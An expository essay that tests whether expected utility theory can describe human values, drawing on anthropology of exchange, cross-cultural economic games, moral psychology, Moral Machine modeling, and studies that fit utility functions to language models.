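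The anthropologist Keith Hart, quoted in Savage Minds' *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), points out that the British have spheres of exchange too. They would think it crazy to ask how many oranges buy an education at Eton, although they pay for both in pounds. His example supports the claim that consequentialism and expected utility are enough to describe human values, because it shows that people can find a comparison absurd and still pay for both things out of one budget.

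Some critics also suspected that the elders kept the spheres apart to protect their own power. By controlling marriages, they could keep younger men working for them. If so, a young man may have been willing to trade brass rods for full rights in a wife but had nobody to trade with. A rule that prevents an exchange limits a person's options, but it doesn't show how he weighs them. Stigler and Becker would give much the same explanation.

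Graeber's evidence is harder to explain this way. A Tiv man without a sister to exchange could get a wife by giving her parents brass rods for years, but the Tiv never considered her completely his. By giving the rods, he acknowledged a debt that only another woman could settle. In many societies, a killer's family similarly gives cattle or shells to the victim's family, but both sides insist that the payment isn't worth a life, and suggesting that it is would be an insult. The giver does exchange something valuable for peace, but anyone who treats the payment as the price of a life misunderstands it and may start another feud.

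Among the Lele of Congo, a man blamed for a death had to give a relative of the dead person authority over a young woman of his own family. No amount of raffia cloth could replace her. Yet a man who had no hope of collecting such a debt could sell his claim to a village for 100 cloths, and the village would then take the woman by force. Graeber notes that 100 cloths was also the price of a slave, and concludes that only violence made people and goods equivalent.

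The sale doesn't prove that the Lele gave a person a finite value in cloth. The village gave up cloth to get a person, which it would do even if it valued people infinitely more. The seller gave up a claim that he thought was hopeless. If he had still had some chance p of collecting the debt, taking the cloth would have meant that

u(100 cloths) ≥ p × u(the woman)

and her value to him would have been finite. But with p at zero, he gave up nothing.

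### Four ways to share a stew

The anthropologist Alan Fiske has a more general theory about why people find some exchanges natural and others offensive. It grew out of his fieldwork with the Moose (pronounced MOH-say) of Burkina Faso. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (Fiske, 1992), he proposes that people everywhere build most of their social life from four *relational models*:

- In *communal sharing*, people treat all members of a group as the same for some purpose, as close relatives often do with food.
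- In *authority ranking*, they pay attention to who is above whom, as soldiers do.
- In *equality matching*, they keep track of who is ahead and by how much, as members of a car pool do.
- In *market pricing*, they compare things by ratios, such as prices, wages or rates of interest.

Suppose Ruth, Sam, Tess and Will share a stew with 12 pieces of meat. The meat cost $24. Ruth paid $12, Sam and Tess paid $6 each, and Will paid nothing.

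| Model | Who gets the meat | If Will eats Tess's three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Anyone in the family takes what they want | He owes nothing |
| Authority ranking | Ruth chooses first, then Sam, Tess and Will | He has insulted someone above him |
| Equality matching | Three pieces each | He owes her three pieces |
| Market pricing | Ruth six, Sam and Tess three each, Will none | He owes her $6 |

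Each model uses a different kind of measurement. Communal sharing only sorts people into categories, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* compares to a questionnaire that classifies people as theists, atheists or agnostics. Authority ranking puts people in order but doesn't measure the distance between them. Equality matching measures differences, and market pricing also measures ratios.

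Expected utility theory needs more than a ranking, because choices under risk also depend on how far apart the utilities are, as with the holiday cities. An observer who knows only that Tess is third in line for meat can't tell whether she would give up that place for a coin toss between first and last.

Equality matching comes closer to expected utility theory because differences have meaning in it, but it involves only addition and subtraction, whereas expected utility theory also multiplies values by probabilities. Market pricing is the only one of the four models that includes multiplication and reduces unlike things to a single measure. It also requires that for any amount of one good, some amount of another is worth more. In Fiske's example, enough kola nuts are worth more than any given horse. The continuity axiom rules out infinite differences in value in much the same way. Fiske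 lists calculations of expected utility as an example of market pricing. If he is right, people who maximize expected utility are using only one of their four ways of dealing with each other.

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reasonably reply that the models describe how people arrange a relationship, and that a person can still have preferences about the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gave Bangkok a number based on choices between gambles on cities, although cities are only categories. An economist could similarly ask Ruth to choose between a sure family dinner and a gamble that leads to either a bigger party or an evening alone. If her choices obey the axioms, they determine a utility function, even if nobody at dinner counts the pieces.

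The models may still help explain and predict what she does. She will probably be offended if Sam hands her $6 for his three pieces, but not if he brings the meat next time. A utility function based only on meat and money would not capture this difference. Fiske's theory can explain why a payment that is normal in a restaurant is taboo at a family table.

Fiske reports support for the theory from fieldwork and from 19 experiments, which used seven methods with people from five cultures. In some of these studies, people who called someone by the wrong name tended to use the name of someone else they had the same kind of relationship with. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science praises the theory for being flexible enough to cover very different cultures. That flexibility is also a weakness, because Fiske allows people to combine the models and each culture to apply them by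 its own rules. Unless an anthropologist can predict which model people will use, the theory can fit almost any exchange afterward. The naming mistakes are good evidence that people classify relationships, but they don't show that people lack a common scale when they choose.

### Dividing money in fifteen societies

Economists and anthropologists have also compared societies by having people play the same game. In the *ultimatum game*, one person offers a stranger a share of some money. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise both get nothing. A stranger who wants only money should accept any offer above zero, so a selfish person who expects this should offer as little as possible. Students' offers usually average 40 to 45 percent, and students reject offers of 20 percent about half the time.

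*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports games played by 564 pairs of people in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to each other, and the stakes were at least a day's wages. The average offer ranged from 25 percent of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent among whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia. The table gives results for some of the other societies.

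| Society | Average offer (percent) | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48 | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44 | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43 | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 13 of 55 |

No society behaved as if everyone were selfish. Offers were higher where people traded more and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating outside the family. Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on both and fitted the formula

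average offer = 0.261 + 0.021C + 0.012M

where C is the rank for cooperation and M combines the ranks for trade, size of settlement and political complexity. For Lamalera, where C is 7 and M is 9, this gives 0.52, compared with an actual average of 0.57. For the Machiguenga of Peru, where C is 1 and M is 4.5, it gives 0.34, compared with an actual 0.26. The two ranks account for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies. But the researchers made the rankings partly by discussion among themselves, and they can't tell whether trade makes people more generous or the reverse.

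An economist can account for these differences between societies by giving each society or person a separate utility function. Group membership explained only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. Most of the variation was among people within the same society, and age, sex, education and wealth didn't consistently explain it. Neither kind of variation shows that one person has several types of value.

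Henrich and colleagues also ran a *public goods game*, in which players contribute money to a pot that grows by half or more before everyone shares it equally. The Orma immediately called it "the harambee game," after the contributions that households make toward a new road or school. They gave 58 percent of their money on average, and a quarter of them gave all of it. In an essay for Evonomics, Henrich argues that such experiments measure norms for dealing with strangers over cash, rather than generosity to family or loyalty to friends. So a Machiguenga man who offers a stranger 15 percent may still share freely with his brother.

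### A utility function that includes fairness

Evidence that people aren't purely selfish doesn't refute expected utility theory, because the theory lets people care about anything. But their utility functions have to include more than money. Someone who cared only about money could still make a generous offer if they feared rejection and disliked risk. But Henrich and colleagues calculated that, for this to explain the offers made by the Shona of Zimbabwe, the Shona would have to value a 50% chance of $9 no more than a certain four cents, which is absurd.

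In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a function that also counts unequal shares. For two people, it is

u = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own money and y is the other person's. The weight α measures how much the first person dislikes having less than the other, and β measures how much they dislike having more.

Suppose someone offers Tess $2 out of $10 and would keep the other $8. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she should reject if her α is above 1/3. If students reject such offers half the time, about half of them would have an α above 1/3. A population with a low α would accept nearly everything, as the Tsimane did. This is a success for the sufficiency claim, because one short formula can reproduce much of the behavior that selfishness can't explain. It also gives a partial explanation, which is that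 people dislike unequal shares.

The Au and Gnau are harder to explain because they rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. If Tess is offered $6 and the other person keeps $4, accepting is worth 6 − 2β, so she should reject only if β is above 3. But anyone with a β above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead. A better explanation is that in Au and Gnau villages a large gift creates a debt, and the giver may demand repayment at an inconvenient time or in the form of political support. A utility function with a penalty for being in debt would fit the rejections, but an observer has to know what gifts mean in these villages before adding that penalty.

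The formula also predicts poorly when the other person can't reject the offer. In this *dictator game*, it implies that people will normally give either nothing or half, depending on whether β is below or above 1/2. But the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane gave 31, 20 and 32 percent on average, and few or none of them gave nothing. A curved penalty for inequality could fit these results, so they are evidence against the simple formula, not utility functions in general.

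### Moral themes that most societies share

Games about money leave out much of what people consider right and wrong. *Separate and unequal* summarizes the anthropologist Richard Shweder's division of morality into three ethics: *autonomy*, which covers harm and fairness; *community*, which covers duties to one's group; and *divinity*, which covers purity. This division later influenced moral foundations theory.

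The three ethics developed from research in the 1980s, in which Shweder and colleagues conducted about 600 interviews in Chicago and the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, using 39 short stories. Brahmin eight-year-olds thought the worst act was the one Atari and colleagues cite, in which a son breaks the rules of mourning for his father. To rank it worst of the 39 acts, the children had to compare it with acts that hurt people. They could evidently rank different kinds of wrong together, although a ranking doesn't show how much worse one act is than another.

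*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* reports that people in collectivist cultures more often justify their moral judgments by convention, while people in individualist cultures more often appeal to abstract principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles at the top. A fairer interpretation is that both groups reason equally well but start from different ideas about how a person relates to society.

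Other evidence shows how much societies have in common. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about the seven kinds of cooperation in Curry's theory, such as helping family and returning favors. As *Trust and Cooperation* notes, the records almost always mentioned these behaviors and described them as good. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed the thief feared nobody. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later searched by computer for words related to the same seven themes in records of another 196 societies. They again found most of the themes in most societies.

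These surveys make it hard to argue that moral values differ completely from one culture to another. However, they show only what ethnographers wrote down, and *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind have gaps and don't represent all cultures equally. The researchers also looked only for themes chosen in advance from Curry's theory.

Agreement between societies doesn't show how values work within one person. All 256 societies could share the same seven values whether people weigh them on a single scale or treat them separately.

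### Accidents and incest

A better test is whether the same person judges different kinds of wrong by different rules. In 2016 the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues reported an experiment on intention with 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. Participants judged people for acts such as stealing, hitting someone, poisoning a water supply or breaking a food taboo, done either on purpose or by accident. Intention or other excuses mattered in every society, but to widely varying degrees. Intention made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Its effect also depended on the kind of wrong.

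The difference between Los Angeles and Yasawa is again one between societies. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened, so cultures may differ in how often they do this.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes such a case in Madagascar. If two relatives commit incest, people there expect a catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent people may suffer, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people clearly understand that intention matters when they discuss other wrongs, and Astuti and Bloch find that they understand this in cases of incest too. In those cases, people are asking two questions at once, one about blame and a more troubling one about what society would be like.

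As in Young and Saxe's experiment, the type of wrong helps predict how much an innocent mistake excuses. But a consequentialist can explain part of the response in Madagascar. If the villagers believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew, they have the same reason to act in both cases, just as people put out a fire whether someone started it deliberately or by accident. To distinguish a special kind of value from an unusual belief about consequences, an anthropologist would have to find people who expect no disaster and see whether they still demand the repair.

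## Whether knowing the kind of value improves prediction

Someone who knows that incest is a taboo in a Malagasy village can guess that an innocent mistake won't fully excuse it. Miller thought this sort of knowledge would help with almost everything people value. He raised the question because of AI systems that have to learn what people want. In his example, the working mother tells a new household AI what she likes, from croissants to Mass, and the system could record only how strong each preference is, or also what kind it is.

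Miller's general argument for recording the type of a value was that people sort things into categories because this helps them learn and generalize. For example, someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it lays eggs. Miller then listed six ways in which types of value differ.

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Openness to trade-offs | People bargain over hotel rooms but not over wedding vows |
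| Links to other values | A devout Muslim's religion says a lot about his diet and little about his taste in films |
| Signaling | People show off their political views more than their wish for an aisle seat |
| Heritability | Genes account for more of the variation in some values than in others |
| Cultural transmission | Cuisines, fashions and religious rituals spread in different ways |
| Change over life | Disgust at certain foods may settle by age 10, while tastes in cuisine keep developing |

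These differences don't all support him equally. Heritability could help the system guess the mother's values from her sister's, but it doesn't show that the mother weighs heritable values differently from her other values when she decides. Openness to trade-offs matters most for the sufficiency claim, because it concerns how one person chooses.

### A label that changes nothing

Charlie Steiner, who works on value learning, objected that a utility function can already represent how a taboo and a taste affect behavior. If it does, tagging a value as a "religious taboo" adds nothing. Steiner suspected that Miller either misunderstood utility functions or wanted the tag for its own sake. Miller replied that a tag would be pointless unless it affected how the system learned, generalized or decided. But he said people treat these types of value very differently, especially in front of others,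 so a system that acts on people's values must also treat them differently.

The two disagree less than this suggests. Steiner accepted that an AI would learn his values faster and better if it represented different values in different ways. His objection is about reproducing behavior, while Miller's best argument is about predicting it. We can test that argument by comparing how well models predict new choices with and without information about the type of value.

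The answer probably depends on how much data they have. Suppose people accept a substitute 80 percent of the time for a food they like, but only 10 percent of the time for a religious service. The household AI has offered the mother *n* substitutes for something, and she has accepted *a* of them. It can estimate the chance that she accepts the next one as

(a + km)/(n + k)

where m is the usual rate for that type of value and k is how many observations the usual rate counts for. Let k be 10, and suppose she has refused the only substitute so far. If it was a muffin instead of a croissant, the estimate for the next one is (0 + 8)/11, or 73 percent. If it was a yoga class instead of Mass, the estimate is (0 + 1)/11, or 9 percent. A system that didn't know the type might start from an average of 45 percent and would estimate 41 percent in both cases. But if she had accepted 300 of 1,000 offers,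 all these methods would give about 30 percent.

Miller imagined an algorithm that learns from every book, film, purchase, vote and sermon on record, and granted that it could in principle discover the types of value by itself.

### Who should the car save?

The closest thing to a real test uses data from the *Moral Machine*, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should save when it must hit one of two groups. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The groups contain up to twenty kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog.

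Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, gave each visitor a separate utility function over features such as "female," "old" and "doctor," so that a female doctor gets the weights for both "female" and "doctor." If u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ the utility of staying on course, then

P(swerve) = 1/(1 + e^(u₀ − u₁))

The model learned from each person's first eight decisions and predicted the next five. It assumed that people in the same group have similar weights, so data from one person informed its predictions about another. Kim and colleagues found that predictions improved when the model used features instead of characters, and when it allowed for both individual and group differences. A version that treated everyone as unrelated did not improve as more people joined the sample.

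This supports the idea that categories help, but it also weakens one of Miller's six arguments. The model learns which weights tend to go together, such as those for infants and pregnant women. A system can therefore learn links between values without being given their types.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analyzed about 15 million of the decisions, all with pedestrians on both sides. They used a single set of weights for everyone and tested each model on decisions left out of its training data.

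| Model | Correct predictions (percent) |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0 |
| Weights for the characters saved | 71.9 |
| Weights and two rules | 75.6 |
| The same, plus six kinds of dilemma | 76.0 |
| The same, after three more rounds of additions | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4 |

The two rules were a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for saving people who were crossing illegally. The six kinds of dilemma were humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. The last row shows how often someone would be right if they already knew what most people chose in every dilemma, so it isn't a true prediction. The remaining errors come from people disagreeing about the same dilemma.

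Agrawal and colleagues call the model with weights alone "utilitarian," but it can value a doctor above a homeless man, which a classical utilitarian wouldn't do for its own sake. A model that only counts those saved predicts much worse. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths reported in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) that, in slightly different data, a model that gave every character the same weight, including the animals, was right 57.1 percent of the time. Giving all humans one weight and all animals another raised this to 63.0 percent.

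One of their dilemmas shows why the kind of dilemma matters. A car will hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerves and hits a cat crossing legally. About 78 percent of people chose to save the woman, but the model with weights and two rules predicted only 41 percent. It had learned penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, which together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People evidently disregard a human's illegal crossing when the alternative is to save a cat. Adding "humans against animals" as a kind of dilemma let the model represent this, but the value of saving the woman then depends on whether the alternative is to save a human or an animal, as the value of Sen's apple depended on how many were left.

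Still, adding all six kinds of value raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. With plenty of data, giving the neural network this information made almost no difference, presumably because it had already learned the kinds from the data. With less data, the information improved its predictions. This is the same pattern as with the muffin and the yoga class, and it is the best evidence here for Miller's view.

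It is only partial evidence, because the labels describe kinds of *dilemma* rather than kinds of value. Every dilemma is about who should die, and none involves a taste, a taboo or a wedding vow. The final model still adds everything into one score for each side, so a defender of the sufficiency claim can fairly say that one scale with the right features predicted these decisions as well as a neural network did.

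Finding those features took some understanding of people's reasons. In one follow-up experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with another adult added to each side. A simple sum predicts the same choice both times, since the added adult counts equally on both sides. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, participants were usually more lenient if the child was alone. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because people think an adult can knowingly break the law but a child can't. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and in only one of the eight where they predicted none.

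A direct test of Miller's claim would need choices about many kinds of value from the same people. One model would be given a few of each person's choices about food, money, friends and religious duties. A second would be given the same choices and the kind of value each involved. A third would be given the same data as the second but with the kinds shuffled, in case the second did better merely because it had more parameters. All three would then predict choices about values absent from their data. Steiner's objection wouldn't apply, because the kind of value would count only if it improved the predictions.

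### Promises and momentary rewards

Before an AI system can learn anything from people's choices, its designers have to decide what it will record. Many systems assume that people try to maximize a sum of *rewards*, which are numbers for how good each moment is:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and aₜ is what the person does then. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a sum of this kind can't easily express a wish to keep a promise.

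Suppose a woman has her neighbor's book on Friday. She may have borrowed it on Monday and promised to return it by Friday, or the neighbor may have given it to her. If she promised, she wants to return it. If it was a gift, she wants to keep it. But if the state on Friday includes only where the book is, it is the same state s in both cases. Monday's reward is already settled, so it adds the same amount whether she returns the book or keeps it. To match her first preference, we need

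R(s, return) > R(s, keep)

and to match her second, we need

R(s, keep) > R(s, return)

No reward function can satisfy both.

The obvious fix is for Friday's state to record whether she made a promise. The two situations then have different states, so returning the book can get the higher reward in one and the lower reward in the other. This works only if the designer knew in advance that promises matter. A designer could instead assign a utility to each complete history. This allows for promises and everything else, but also for the degenerate function that fits any behavior. A *reward machine* is a compromise that stores only a few facts about the past, such as whether a promise is outstanding, and changes the rewards accordingly.

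This gives the designer a practical reason to care about types of value. To predict whether the mother will eat a croissant, a system may need little information beyond whether she is hungry. Predictions about promises require a record of what people said, and predictions about a Tiv man's prestige require a record of what he traded for his cow. A utility function can make these predictions once the system records the relevant facts, but the type of value helps determine which facts are relevant.

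### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing human decisions in three stages. People first *evaluate* their options by each value separately. They then *commensurate*, comparing the results and, where they can, forming an overall preference. Finally, they *decide*.

Suppose the mother's employer offers her $200 for an extra shift on Sunday morning. She evaluates how the shift would affect her income, her religious duties and her baby. When she commensurates, she might decide that $200 is worth missing Mass once. She might rule out missing Mass and consider the money only if she can attend in the evening. Or she might be unable to compare the money with Mass, just as the violinist couldn't compare her two jobs. In the last stage, she accepts, refuses or asks for time to think.

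The ordinary utility function is a special case of the three-stage model in which the second stage always uses the same weights. The model can also represent a taboo, a gap in someone's preferences, or a person who weighs values differently at home and at work. It allows for habit too, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think people go through all three stages every time.

The model also allows for values that an observer can't reduce to a few measurable features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, people have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action makes it easier. In the fishing-hook experiment, people similarly had to imagine what would happen if everyone used the hook. A label such as "helpful" therefore stands for a procedure that people can apply to new situations, which makes it more useful for prediction than a number assigned to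 past ones.

But the model's flexibility is also its main weakness. If researchers can choose a new way of commensurating for each decision, they can explain any decision afterward. To make predictions, they need to know when people will use fixed weights, refuse to trade, or be unable to compare. Miller would say this depends on the type of value, which is plausible for taboos, but the model doesn't specify which types of value lead to which response.

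A system also needs a source from which to learn these procedures. Spizzirri points out that someone who picks A over B may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim or a wish to fit in, or may have misunderstood the options. He argues that no amount of further data on behavior can resolve the ambiguity, because facts about what people choose can't settle what they *ought* to choose. He may be right about that, but Miller's question is about what people do value, and further choices can often help answer it. A whim tends to pass, and someone who only wants to fit in may choose differently in private.

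Some researchers avoid the second stage by keeping objectives separate and listing every option that no other option beats on all of them. Wang explains that such a list can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. If one plan keeps the mother's baby safe and another gets her a free croissant, both stay on the list because each is better in one respect, even though the mother would find the choice easy.

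*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) presents a model in which one person has several priorities that can conflict. The model treats all priorities as the same kind of object and as commensurable, so it has no separate category for taboos. The paper notes that researchers could add taboos to the part of the model that turns priorities into answers, but this would assume that a refusal to trade is only a fact about behavior and not part of the person's basic commitments. This is close to the disagreement between Steiner and Miller. If the two versions predict the same choices, Steiner can say that the difference between them doesn't matter. But they might still predict different things about what someone does when she learns that nobody is watching, or whether she feels guilty after giving in.

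### Utility functions for language models

The most ambitious recent attempts to fit one utility function to many kinds of outcome have used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that

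P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a standardized difference into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

This formula fit larger language models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples violated transitivity. Larger models also valued lotteries more closely in line with expected utility theory. When Mazeika and colleagues let the models answer questions freely, the largest named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

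These results slightly support the sufficiency claim because they show that outcomes of very different kinds can fit on one scale without much contradiction. But the models had to answer "A" or "B," so they couldn't refuse a trade or report that they were unable to compare the outcomes. The method can therefore assign a value to any outcome. It implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model's answers to direct questions may contradict that preference. Most people would reject the question, and a description of their values has to include that refusal.

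The study also contains little evidence about people, because language models simulated its "politicians" and the "citizens" in its imaginary assembly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites one comparison in which language models chose more consistently than people in gambling-style tasks and another in which the models were less patient than people. A utility function that fits a language model well could therefore fit the people who wrote its training text much less well.

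Even for language models, predicting one kind of choice doesn't guarantee predicting another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and other texts for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. If the utilities measured what the models were motivated to bring about, the models should have written better when a win would fund something they ranked highly. Other language models, which weren't told what was at stake, preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

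The models could have written better, because telling them to try hard produced the preferred text 76.8 percent of the time. They wrote worse when a win would fund something plainly harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor. Their utilities therefore predicted what they would choose in a survey but not how well they would work for it. People can show a similar gap. For example, a shopper may sincerely want to protect endangered species but buy products that harm them.

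Miller gave a related warning that a system learning human values may get someone's taste in food and films right but still get her sexual, political or religious values wrong. Its designers should therefore test it on each type of value separately. They need a list of types to do this, even if the system infers the types itself or uses no labels.
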